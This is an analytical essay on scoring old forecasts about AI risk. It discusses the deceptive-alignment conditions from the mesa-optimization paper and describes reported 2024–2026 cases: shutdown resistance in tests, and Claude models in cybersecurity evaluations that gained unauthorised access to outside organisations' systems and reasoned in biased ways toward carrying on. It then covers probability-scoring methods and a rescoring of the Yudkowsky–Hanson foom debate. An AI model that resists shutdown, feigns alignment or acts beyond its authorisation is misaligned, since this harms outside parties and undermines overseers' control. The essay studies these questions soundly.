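Another claim is that search has a greater advantage over ready-made rules in more varied environments. Training has a fixed amount of optimization power, P. It can put all of P into ready-made rules, divided among N different situations, or use f(x) of it to build a search that contributes x in every situation and put the rest into rules. With the search, each situation gets (P − f(x))/N + x. Suppose P is 100, and building a search that contributes 5 takes 60. With 4 situations, rules alone provide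 25 each, while the search and the remaining rules provide 15. With 100 situations, rules alone provide 1 each, while the search and the remaining rules provide 5.4.

Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it still implies a forecast about the limiting case. That forecast would be less credible if researchers found no more internal search in networks trained on very varied tasks than in comparable networks trained on narrow ones.

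The most alarming possibility in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer performs well in training only so that training won't change its objective. Three conditions "must be satisfied" for this to happen:

1. The system's objective extends beyond the next change that training makes to it.
2. It has some model of the objective that training selects for.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

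These are necessary conditions, so the claim has the form "only if". A deceptively aligned system that lacked one of them would refute it, but an honest system that met all three would not. The paper later makes the stronger claim that a mesa-optimizer that meets the other conditions is "likely to become deceptively aligned" once it has a model of the training objective. An honest system that met the conditions would be some evidence against that claim. Many current models can explain how training works, which goes some way toward meeting the second condition. We don't yet know whether they have lasting objectives of their own, so the stronger claim is also unresolved.

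### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

Supporters of these texts point to models that have acted to avoid shutdown in tests, or have pursued a task at other people's expense. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, discusses the behaviour of OpenAI's o1. It calls shutdown resistance one of several basic drives "that AIs are beginning to exhibit", and adds that experts had predicted such scenarios for years.

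The best-documented misbehaviour outside a simulation comes from cybersecurity tests. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September covered a fourth incident. The evaluators had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

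Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. The September assessment withdrew that explanation and identified two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm.

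The recklessness fits part of what Omohundro expected. In the 2008 talk, he warned that systems with harmless-sounding goals would acquire resources regardless of who got hurt. People assigned these models a narrow exercise, and the models damaged outsiders' interests while pursuing it.

The incidents fit the other drives poorly. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. In some cases the models tried to stop the task, which is nearly the opposite of a chess robot that resists the end of its game. One model stopped once it recognised that its surroundings were real, though in most reruns it continued. The incidents are therefore weak evidence for a drive to acquire resources and no evidence for self-protection. They also do not support the stronger claims about deception in the other two texts.

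Poor test design explains how these models could reach outsiders much better than it explains why they carried on. The exercises asked the models to attack something, the usual safeguards were off, and the instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic reran parts of its test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But when Anthropic edited Claude Mythos 5's test to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model behaved much as before, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. The connection to the outside also wasn't always accidental. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access when it took unauthorised actions in a separate test.

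Others would attribute the behaviour to training. Language models learn from human writing, which includes decades of fiction about machines that refuse to be switched off, and quite possibly Omohundro's papers. A model that resists shutdown could be imitating those stories. Training may also have rewarded finishing tasks so consistently that persistence became a habit. Anthropic looked for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one. The reasoning did not become more common during the reinforcement learning runs Anthropic examined, which suggests that the tasks in those runs weren't directly rewarding it.

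Resistance is weaker evidence for the theory if imitation is also a plausible explanation. In the earlier example, a reader who thought the theory and its rival equally likely would become 90% confident in the theory after seeing an advanced system resist. That assumed a 10% chance of resistance if the rival were true. If the rival includes imitation and that chance is 60%, the same observation raises confidence only from 50% to 60%.

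An experiment could separate these explanations. Omohundro's argument implies that a system will resist shutdown only when being off would hinder its goal. Resistance that comes from imitation or habit doesn't depend on the goal in this way. Researchers could therefore give a model the same task twice, once where shutdown would prevent its completion and once where another system would finish the work just as well. If the model resists equally often in both cases, the argument about drives probably isn't the explanation.

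There is some indirect evidence on whether such behaviour is difficult to prevent, as Soares and colleagues expected. In a simulated version of one exercise, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Additional alignment training also reduced biased reasoning. Developers can evidently reduce these faults a good deal but have not eliminated them, which is roughly what we would expect if they were difficult to prevent. But these faults are recklessness and bad reasoning about evidence, while the forecast was about systems that deceive or manipulate their programmers because their goals differ. A fair scorer would want to see that behaviour before giving the forecast much credit.

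## Assigning probabilities to words and scoring them

The credit or blame a forecast deserves depends on how confidently it was made, and the old texts about AI express confidence in words. Omohundro wrote that the AI drives he described "will" appear, Soares and colleagues called one outcome "quite likely", and Hubinger and colleagues wrote "plausibly". Scoring these claims requires turning the words into numbers, and anyone who does that after the outcome is known will be tempted to pick numbers that suit it. For example, in 2006 the private intelligence company Stratfor gave an Iranian ayatollah a "fair chance" of joining a powerful assembly. Its analysts could later remember that as a high or low probability, depending on whether he got in.

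### The inferred probability method

The example comes from Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, who worked out a way to score political forecasts written in vague language. It has four steps:

1. Extract the events. Someone lists every future event that the document forecasts without a condition, and keeps the original wording even when it is vague.
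2. Infer probabilities. Several readers get the list and the document. Each writes down how probable the document makes each event, whatever they believe themselves, and may decline to answer. If the document gives no time period, the researchers specify one. They then average the answers.
3. Judge the outcomes. Outcome raters, who see neither the document nor the probabilities, get each event as a bare statement in the past tense. Nothing in it shows whether the document expected the event. Working separately, they answer true, probably true, don't know, probably false or false.
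4. Score the probabilities against the outcomes, as one would for any numerical forecast.

A 2007 US intelligence estimate, for example, said that Syria continued to shelter exiled members of Iraq's Baath party. Three readers put the implied probability that this would continue at 0.90, 0.95 and 0.70, for an average of 0.85. Both raters judged that it did continue, so the error was 0.15. The same document called Turkey "determined" to eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. The readers put the implied probability that Turkey would succeed at 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50. The raters disagreed about whether it had succeeded, so the event was not scored.

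In the full trial, Lehner and colleagues took 237 events from 14 documents by Stratfor, the defence publisher Jane's and the US intelligence community. Three people read all 14 documents, and on the 201 events to which all three assigned a probability, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One reader's average probability was 0.71 and another's was 0.62. Some people find more confidence than others in the same prose, which is a good reason to have several readers.

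When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. Lehner and colleagues calculated that each rater was probably right about 88% of the time, and correcting for the raters' mistakes barely changed the results. But 50 of the 237 events got no usable verdict. That share would probably be higher for forecasts from an essay on machine intelligence, since it is harder to check whether a machine understands than whether Syria sheltered someone.

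Blinding the raters will also be harder, because anyone qualified to judge whether an AI system has resisted shutdown has probably heard of the people who predicted it. Mixing in events predicted in rival texts, and some that nobody predicted, would at least make it harder for raters to guess whose forecast each answer favours.

### Why the error looked large

The documents' probabilities differed from the outcomes by 0.356 on average. This isn't impressive, since answering 50% to everything would have given 0.5, and the events that didn't happen had an average probability of 0.52. But the documents were well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 80%, for example, happened about 80% of the time. The average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency was 0.11, slightly better than the roughly 0.15 that Lehner and colleagues derive from Philip Tetlock's large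 study of political experts.

They attribute the contrast to what authors choose to write about. Few people write about foregone conclusions, and most prefer to describe what they think will happen rather than what won't. Imagine a forecaster who assigns probabilities to 100 events but reveals only ten, all close to 75%. Even with perfect calibration, the expected error is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. The error of 0.356 is therefore weak evidence of the analysts' skill. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) notes the same problem in medicine, where doctors assign many probabilities near 0.5 when a disease lacks clear-cut symptoms, and so score poorly however good they are.

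Theoretical writing about AI is at least as selective. Writers focused on what was disputed and left out hundreds of safe predictions that would have improved their average scores. Calibration is less affected by this selection, but measuring it takes dozens of events, and an essay may contain only ten. The practical solution is to compare the text's probabilities with someone else's for the same events, so that the questions are equally hard for both.

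### The check for hindsight

Eleven of the documents were years old when the readers saw them, so the readers could have known what happened. The other three were Stratfor's forecasts for 2011, which the readers saw in March of that year. If knowing the outcomes had biased the readers, the older documents should have looked more accurate. But the older Stratfor documents looked slightly less accurate than the 2011 ones, with an error of 0.38 on 59 forecasts compared with 0.31 on 52.

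This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the two groups contain different forecasts about different years. One document, the 2011 forecast for Sudan, accounts for the difference. Readers thought it made 14 events very improbable (7.5% on average), and none of them happened. Without the Sudan documents, the errors are about 0.39 for forecasts read afterwards and 0.40 for those read in advance. (The second figure relies on the published total for the group, since the published row for Iran and Iraq in 2011 is inconsistent with it.) A bias of the size Fischhoff found could easily go unnoticed in samples this small and poorly matched. Lehner and colleagues did not claim a general result, and they advised including some readers who know nothing about the subject.

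### Conditional forecasts

A more serious limitation for AI writing is that the protocol's first step left out every event that depended on another event, and most claims in AI theory are conditional. Applying that rule strictly to "Corrigibility" or "Risks from Learned Optimization" would discard nearly everything people argue about in those papers.

The obvious extension is to ask readers, "If the condition is met, how probable does the text make the result?" The answer counts only if the condition is met, just as a conditional bet is called off if its condition fails. This seems workable, but the agreement of 0.70 doesn't carry over. The readers behind that figure were estimating whether named governments would do fairly concrete things within a few years. Estimating what an essay implies about a kind of machine that didn't exist when it was written is a different task, so agreement on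 it would have to be measured separately.

### Do readers report the text or themselves?

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) applied the method to 99 questions drawn from 41 US intelligence reports. It compared the reports with a prediction market in which intelligence staff traded points on the same questions. The probabilities that experienced analysts inferred from the reports were off by 0.416 on average, and the market's prices by 0.302.

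On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers had answered, their answers differed by 0.5 or more. Stastny and Lehner have a sensible rule for such cases. If the inferred probabilities cluster, their average fairly reflects what the document says, whatever its authors intended, but wide scatter is evidence that the document made no meaningful forecast.

The readers had stated their own opinion on each question just before reading the report. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, thought it implausible that they could then set that opinion aside. He found a correlation of 0.52 between what the readers believed and what they said the reports implied, and concluded that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts, not with the reports.

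Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that two sets of estimates can correlate without bias. Someone who guesses Toronto's average temperature for each month, and then copies the forecasts from a weather site, will produce two closely correlated lists because both show warm summers and cold winters, yet the copying is unbiased. To separate bias from this kind of agreement, they correlated one reader's opinions with another reader's inferences. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader. They estimated that bias explained roughly 12% of the variation in the inferred probabilities.

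This is a good answer for political reports, but it works less well for old writing about AI. Comparing readers can reveal only the beliefs on which they differ. Every reader in 2026 knows that chatbots arrived, and if that knowledge affects all their readings, it will raise both correlations together and the test won't detect it.

### How likely is "likely"?

Readers disagree partly because they attach different probabilities to the same words. Kucharski published the results of an online quiz in *CAPphrase*, in which over 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026) tabulated the answers in *Tidy Tuesday*. The last column leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of the answers.

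| Phrase | Median answer | Range of the middle 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Will happen | 100% | 91–100% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |

In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski points out that British intelligence officially uses "realistic possibility" for a 40–50% chance, while the public's interpretations span a much wider range. People agree much more closely about what "will happen" means than about "might happen", so Omohundro's "will" is easier to score than a "might", which could mean a probability above or below the common opinion of the time. The phrases people were asked to interpret didn't include "plausibly".

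Official definitions of probability phrases help only if readers see them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the reports' writers had in mind. The answers overlapped with the official ranges by 32% on average. Printing the official numbers in brackets after each phrase raised the overlap to 66%.

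Readers also tend to interpret extreme probability words as less extreme than intended, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. A bold essay's forecasts may therefore seem milder than its author meant, which reduces both the gains and the losses in its score. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a phrase's meaning can also depend on how common people think the event is. Someone who now regards chatbots as inevitable might take "chatbots are likely" to mean 85%, where a reader in 2009 would have taken it to mean 60%.

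Asking a language model what probability a word implies would be cheaper than asking a human panel, but the model's numbers need checking against a panel's before anyone relies on them. AIhub describes a study in which models diverged from people on words such as "likely", and often gave more rigid estimates when a prompt said "she" instead of "he".

### Two scores and a worked example

A claim's Brier score is the squared error of the probability assigned to it, so a claim given 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) lists both among the strictly proper scores, which means forecasters expect their best score only if they state what they really believe.

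The absolute error that Lehner and colleagues report is easier to understand but isn't a proper score. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects an error of 0.42 from stating 70%, but only 0.30 from claiming certainty. This scoring would therefore reward overstatement in old texts.

If a text implies probability *p* for an event, its score relative to a baseline probability *b* is its log score minus the baseline's. With logarithms to base 2, the text scores log₂(*p*/*b*) bits if the event happens and log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*)) bits if it doesn't. A score of one bit means that the text gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the baseline did.

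Suppose a passage has two admissible readings. The event has a probability of 0.2 on the weaker reading and 0.7 on the stronger one. Six readers in ten choose the weaker, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the mixed probability is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.4. An informed person of the period would have said 0.25.

| Reading | Probability | Bits if the event happens | Bits if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
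| Weaker | 0.2 | −0.32 | +0.09 |
| Stronger | 0.7 | +1.49 | −1.32 |
| Mixed | 0.4 | +0.68 | −0.32 |

After the event happens, an admirer can correctly calculate a gain of 1.49 bits and a critic a loss of 0.32, because they read the text differently. The mixed score is positive, at +0.68, even though most of the readers thought the text implied a lower probability for the event than other people gave it. The verdict should be "undetermined", because the sign of the score depends on the reading.

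Another reason not to rely on the mixed score is that it rewards ambiguity. The log score of a mixture is never lower than the weighted average of its parts' scores, so an ambiguous essay scores higher when we average the two probabilities than when we average the two *scores*. Averaging the scores here gives 0.6 × (−0.32) + 0.4 × 1.49 = +0.40.

This verdict is undetermined for any baseline between 0.2 and 0.7, so there is no need to settle whether the baseline was 0.25 or 0.35. At 0.15 both readings score better than the baseline and the text is ahead, while at 0.75 both score worse.

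A text that gives an event a probability of 1 loses infinitely many bits if the event doesn't happen, and no later success can make up for that. A failed prediction loses 5.6 bits relative to a baseline of 0.5 if "will" is read as 0.99, and 3.3 bits if it is read as 0.95. The scorer should set a maximum probability in advance and also report the Brier score, which can't exceed 1 for a single claim.

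### Finding a baseline

The best baseline is a survey in which informed people answered the same question at about the time the text appeared, but surveys rarely match this closely. A survey about "human-level AI" gives a probability for fluent conversation only if the scorer assumes that the two arrive together, which may be the point in dispute. A survey of people at a conference devoted to the author's own theory also can't serve as the baseline, because it doesn't show what someone without that theory would expect.

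Without a survey, the scorer can give texts by several rival authors of the period to the same panel of readers and average the probabilities they infer. Using a single rival is risky because that person's forecast may have been unusually bad. Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion by 1967, and Dreyfus plainly didn't expect one. No computer won the title by then, so if readers infer a probability of 0.9 from Simon and 0.05 from Dreyfus, Dreyfus beats Simon by log₂(0.95/0.1), or 3.2 bits. But if most informed people in 1965 would have said 0.15, he beats them by only log₂(0.95/0.85), or 0.16 bits. In that case, he deserves credit for being more accurate than Simon but little for special insight into computers.

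Stastny and Lehner's study shows that some baselines are hard to beat. The reports' error of 0.416 was lower than the 0.5 that comes from always saying 50%, but higher than the market's error and the 0.371 error of the guesses readers made before opening the reports. Mandel, using Brier scores, found no significant difference between those guesses and the market.

Hindsight can inflate a baseline set in 2026. The score depends on the ratio between the inferred probability and the baseline, so the error partly cancels if hindsight raises both by a similar factor, which it may not do. A survey printed in 2009 avoids the problem at least for the baseline, so even a poorly matched survey is useful.

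### Related claims and open ones

Scoring each item in a list separately can count one success or mistake several times. Lehner and colleagues scored a single sentence in the Iraq estimate, which said that outside powers were not likely to be a major driver of violence or of stability, as two events. The problem is larger in essays on AI. An author who expected machines to handle language late might also have expected translation, essay-writing and customer service by computer to arrive late. Language models proved all four forecasts wrong at about the same time, so adding up the losses would count one mistake four times.

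The exact remedy is to score each further claim given the earlier ones. Take two events that both happen, each with a probability of 0.7 in the text and 0.25 in the baseline. Scored separately, they earn 2 × 1.49, or nearly 3 bits. But if the first event raises the probability of the second to 0.95 in the text and 0.90 in the baseline, the second adds only log₂(0.95/0.90), or 0.08 bits, for a total of 1.56. Readers may struggle to infer such conditional probabilities from an essay. A rougher method is to group the claims that depend on the same assumption, average the scores within each group, and count each group once.

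Claims without a deadline create a different distortion. Scoring them only once they are settled favours enthusiasts over sceptics, because "Machines will one day do X" can only come true and "No machine will ever do X" can only fail. Lehner and colleagues supply a time period when a claim lacks one, which helps here. Readers can estimate the probability the text implies for X happening by the end of 2026, so every claim on the list can be scored on the same day.

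Some claims will remain open anyway, because they name a later date or because raters can't agree. The scorer shouldn't count these as half right, but can calculate the total twice, once as if every open claim had been resolved in the author's favor and once as if none had. If both totals have the same sign, the open claims don't affect the verdict.

### Scoring a range

Readers may prefer to give each claim in a text a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.7, instead of a single number, and there is a mathematical literature on scoring such ranges. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives a simple test for a set of them. The set passes if the number of events that happened falls between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. Ten claims at 0.2 to 0.7 pass if between two and seven come true. The weakness of this test is that a text always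 passes if all its claims are given a range of 0 to 1.

A range of dates allows a stricter test. Konek describes the interval score, which US forecasters used during the Covid-19 pandemic. The score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the truth falls outside it, and lower is better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance missed. If a text implies that fluent chatbots will arrive between 2035 and 2055 and they arrive in 2022, it scores 20 + 10 × 13 = 150. A vaguer forecast of 2015 to 2060 scores 45.

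There is no equally good solution for ranges of probability. Konek cites a 2012 proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that no continuous, single-number score is strictly proper for pairs of lower and upper probabilities. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace the difficulty to indecision, because one option may look better at one end of the range and worse at the other, and the range does not determine which end to use. They propose that the person who will use the forecast state how they will combine the possibilities, for example by averaging them or by assuming the worst.

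For old texts, this means announcing the rule before looking at the outcomes. In the worked example, averaging the probabilities gives +0.68, assuming the worst gives −0.32, and a third rule, which puts a text ahead only if every admissible reading does, gives "undetermined". The scorer also needs to announce whether the forecasts will be judged by score or by calibration. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, show that the imprecise forecast with the best score can be badly calibrated, so someone who chose between the two measures afterwards could often find a flattering one.

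### The objection of false precision

Many people who write forecasts dislike assigning probabilities to words and scoring them. Some told Lehner and colleagues that numbers convey an artificial precision and mislead readers, and Wintle and colleagues cite a similar worry about an "illusion of rigor". The objection is stronger for a 2009 essay whose author never thought in percentages, because a precise score such as +0.68 bits would be based on a probability the author never had in mind.

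Lehner and Stastny answer that they measure how readers understood the document, and that they never assumed the author had a true probability in mind. An author who wrote "fair chance" may have meant nothing more than that. This answer suits intelligence reports, because their readers were the kind of people the reports were written for. It is weaker for an old essay written for readers in 2009. A panel in 2026 needs the comments and replies from that period, and even then it is reconstructing how those readers would have understood the text.

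A better reply is that people who refuse to use numbers are still guessing. Anyone who says that events have vindicated an essay has already judged that the essay implied a higher probability for those events than other people gave them. That is a claim about *p* and *b*, and writing them down lets a critic see which one to dispute.

The objection is right that inferred probabilities aren't precise to two decimal places. More than half of the answers in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of ten, so a difference of 0.03 between two inferred probabilities means nothing. It makes sense to publish the spread of the readers' answers, round the scores, and conclude only that a score is ahead of the baseline, behind it, or undetermined. Readers who can't agree even roughly on a number may still be able to say which of two authors would have been more surprised by an event.

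## Scoring the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate of 2008

In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about what would happen once machines could improve themselves. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and that the economy would then grow much faster. Yudkowsky thought it likely that at some point a single AI would become far more capable than everything else on Earth, over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", which he called "foom". Hanson expected AIs to improve together with the companies and markets around them, so that no single system could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

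Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted the team to build tools that would help it build better ones, which is roughly how a self-improving AI would grow. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became dominant. Hanson argued that this was because most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart's team and an AI to recursion, since an AI could redesign its own mind and the team could only redesign its tools.

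MIRI later collected the exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The book also contains a transcript of a 2011 in-person debate, some later posts by Hanson and a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky, so a quotation from it isn't necessarily from 2008. It includes the authors' comments but not other readers', and the posts have small corrections.

The debate suits the method because the record has clear limits and each man's view can be compared with the other's. Early in the debate, they also agreed on much of what would decide it. On 16 November Hanson listed factors that would let one competitor pull far ahead, such as quality that depends on a few crucial design choices, and factors that would keep competitors close, such as shared standards and leaks of information. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. Both men therefore thought that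 whether AI designs became standardised would bear on their central dispute.

The debate mostly lacks probabilities, which makes it hard to score. Hanson raised this difficulty himself when Yudkowsky posted a list of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 that were going badly. Hanson commented that scoring them would require a probability for each item and somebody else's forecast of the same things. Without these, he wrote, "we are stuck trying to guess".

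### The 2023 scoring

In 2023 the LessWrong user 1a3orn went through the book's roughly 700 pages and scored its predictions. 1a3orn included only predictions on which strong evidence had come in since 2008, most of which the authors had affirmed more than once. For each, 1a3orn imagined one person who had believed Hanson and another who had believed Yudkowsky, and asked which of the two would have been more surprised by what happened. This is a rough way to compare log scores without numbers, because an outcome is more surprising to whoever thought it less likely.

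| Issue | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a hand-built database of facts | Mostly "bogus" | "a truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" | Yudkowsky |
| Simulating a scanned human brain | AI will probably come first | Simulation is slightly more likely to come first | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Trading learned content between AIs | Their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language" | Designs will converge, which makes trading easier | Hanson |
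| Sharing better algorithms | Improvements "are likely to stay local" | They will spread as designs converge | Hanson |
| Computing power | AI will be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware" | Successes come "when hardware costs fall enough" for old methods | Hanson |
| Accumulated human knowledge | A good architecture can skip most of it | An AI will need it | Undecided |
| Insights needed | "about ten" | Thousands, mostly small | Undecided |

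1a3orn concluded that Hanson's record looked a little better, and could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson.

Choosing items by whether the evidence had come in means choosing them with the results in view, so another reader might have picked a different seven. The rule also excludes the question the two men were actually debating, because foom had neither happened nor been ruled out by 2023. And two of Hanson's three wins depend on one assumption, that AI designs would stay as different from one another as they were in 2008. If they count as a single mistake by Yudkowsky, the tally is two each. (One of Yudkowsky's two is worth little, because Hanson thought brain simulation only marginally more likely to come first.)

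### Cyc and what it implies about Hanson

Douglas Lenat's team built Cyc by writing down facts about the world, one at a time, in a logical language. Hanson's praise for Cyc is too vague to score. He also hedged it, telling Yudkowsky that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best ability to pursue first.

The same post contains a more definite, conditional claim. Hanson wrote that if knowing a lot is anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, he would expect serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, since no other source came close to it. Language models met the condition because they depend on enormous amounts of knowledge, but they get it from ordinary text and don't need Cyc. So Hanson's claim fails even if he was right that knowledge matters. He had overlooked the web as a source, much as Dreyfus overlooked the library of master games.

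One commenter on 1a3orn's post thought this mistake should count for far more. On this view, a person who admired Cyc must have expected intelligence to require custom engineering for every skill, and so would have ruled out deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. It would then be odd to credit that person with foreseeing how much computing power deep learning would need.

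There is some support for this in 2008, when Hanson found it reasonable that people would have to code knowledge by hand until a system could read and learn for itself. That is close to the reverse of what happened. But in 2011 he wrote approvingly of "massive data beating elegant theories", and expected superintelligences to depend on vast content and computing resources, which describes deep learning well. The commenter is right that the two statements conflict, but that doesn't mean the first cancels the second. The later date does matter, because Hanson's best line about hardware, the one in the table, comes from the same 2011 post, so he should get credit for it from that year.

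### Verdicts that other readers would reverse

1a3orn called Hanson "the clear winner" on whether AI systems would trade learned content. Developers adapt language models to handle images, reuse trained networks for new tasks, and can merge two related image generators by averaging their internal settings. Several commenters were surprised and would have given the point to Yudkowsky. One observed that companies mostly train each new system from scratch, which a casual observer might not have expected. Averaging works well only for networks that started out the same, and two separately trained language models can't simply exchange what they have learned. Others answered that hobbyists were already moving GPT-4's abilities into smaller models by training them on its outputs.

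Both sides have a case because the passage can be read in two ways. Read narrowly, Yudkowsky claimed that separately built AIs would find it hard to exchange concepts directly, and this has held up. But he was trying to show that one AI's gains would stay with it. That follows only if rivals have no cheap way to copy what the leader has learned, and training on the leader's outputs is a fairly cheap way. Because his argument depends on this broader claim, the point still goes to Hanson.

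The verdict on sharing algorithms needs a different correction. Yudkowsky's strongest claim is that improvements will "definitely stay put" *if* AI projects have "completely incommensurable architectures" at the time of a takeoff. Nearly all the leading systems now use one architecture, the transformer, so the condition looks unlikely to be met and the claim shouldn't be scored as a failure. His separate expectation that the variety of architectures in 2008 would last does count against him. He told Hanson that anyone who thought otherwise would have to make the case. Hanson did, citing steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail as examples of the strange variety that new technologies go through before they settle on an obvious design.

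Companies can still use secrecy to keep their improvements to themselves. The testing organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". An improvement that only worked on Anthropic's own systems wouldn't need this protection. The barrier is therefore secrecy, which Hanson's list had allowed for under leaks of information, and not the incompatibility Yudkowsky described.

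Of the two undecided items, the one about human knowledge has since gained the more useful evidence. Yudkowsky argued that a better architecture had let humans overtake species with a head start of millions of years. Hanson thought that if people with somewhat better brains started again in a forest without any culture, the rest of us would still outcompete them. 1a3orn left the item undecided because GPT-4 had learned from a large share of everything people have written, while a program for the board game Go had learned without any human examples. One commenter would already have scored the item for Hanson.

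Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested something close to this. They trained small models with different combinations of the published training recipe and public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. This is moderate evidence for Hanson, even though the largest run used about a ten-millionth of the computing that goes into a leading model, and some of the gain from better text comes from cleverer filtering rather than more human knowledge.

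The count of insights remains hard to score because neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had said how large an idea must be to count as one. OpenAI's Sam Altman described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3, which seems to fit Hanson's view. A commenter replied that the main difference was more computing power, and expected somebody to match GPT-4 within a few years using very simple code, which would fit Yudkowsky's view better.

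Another commenter thought only two issues on the list were clear enough to call and would have postponed judgement on the rest. Yudkowsky expected AI to change a great deal by the time it took off, so today's systems may show little about that period. This caution is right for claims about the takeoff itself, but too generous for claims about what researchers would need to get there, since those describe years we have now lived through.

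### Yudkowsky's case that he came off better

Yudkowsky has said more than once that events had supported his view more than Hanson's. He argued this at length in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017). AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had a simpler design than its predecessors, learned only by playing against itself, and became superhuman after three days.

Yudkowsky argued that centuries of human Go knowledge had turned out to be unnecessary, and that one laboratory had pulled ahead without buying parts from a wide market of suppliers. He also stressed that Go programs took only two years to go from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human, and that they hadn't needed to improve themselves to do it.

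In the same MIRI post, Yudkowsky admits that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and that he lost money betting against the pace of its gains. He counts this as evidence for his side of the debate, because reality "held a more extreme position than I did". Under the surprise test, an author who was surprised can still do better than a rival who should have been more surprised. But his argument only works if AlphaGo Zero contradicted something Hanson believed.

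Hanson replied that it didn't. He wrote that simple tools, such as those for sorting lists and linear regression, have long beaten people at narrow tasks. He doubted that a few such tools could do work as varied as a whole economy's, and one more tool is little evidence either way. This seems right about Go, a closed game with fixed rules.

The rest of Hanson's reply has aged badly. He said the best evidence would be the complexity of the first strong and broad systems. Language models are broad, and 1a3orn describes GPT-3 as mostly a single giant transformer. Nobody assembled it from specialised parts, though Hanson could answer that the complexity is in what it learned. He also estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. Both statements date from 2017, so they don't belong in a score for 2008, but a longer record would have to include them.

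Yudkowsky made a broader claim in later conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He recalled pointing out to Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and design cars anyway, which suggests that one kind of intelligence carries over to many tasks. He also said that Hanson did not think something like GPT-3 should exist. 1a3orn read this as a claim to have predicted that simple architectures would generalise. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex", and could not find the argument.

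Yudkowsky claimed less than that paraphrase suggests. He said that he had expected *complex* architectures to generalise, and that GPT-3 was both simpler and more general than he had argued. His writing from the period supports this weaker claim. In the book he compares an AI with human-like skill in only one field to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. He doubted that anyone could build an AI that could do biology research but couldn't learn many other jobs. His earlier paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" treated a mind as a complicated system of specialised, interdependent parts, which fits the word "complex" and would contradict a claim to have foreseen simplicity.

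What he says about Hanson also has some support, since Hanson asked in November 2008 whether a single "smarts" parameter could really sum up what diverse AIs can do. But Hanson was only expressing doubt, which doesn't rule out GPT-3. A fair score would credit Yudkowsky for expecting breadth but not for simplicity.

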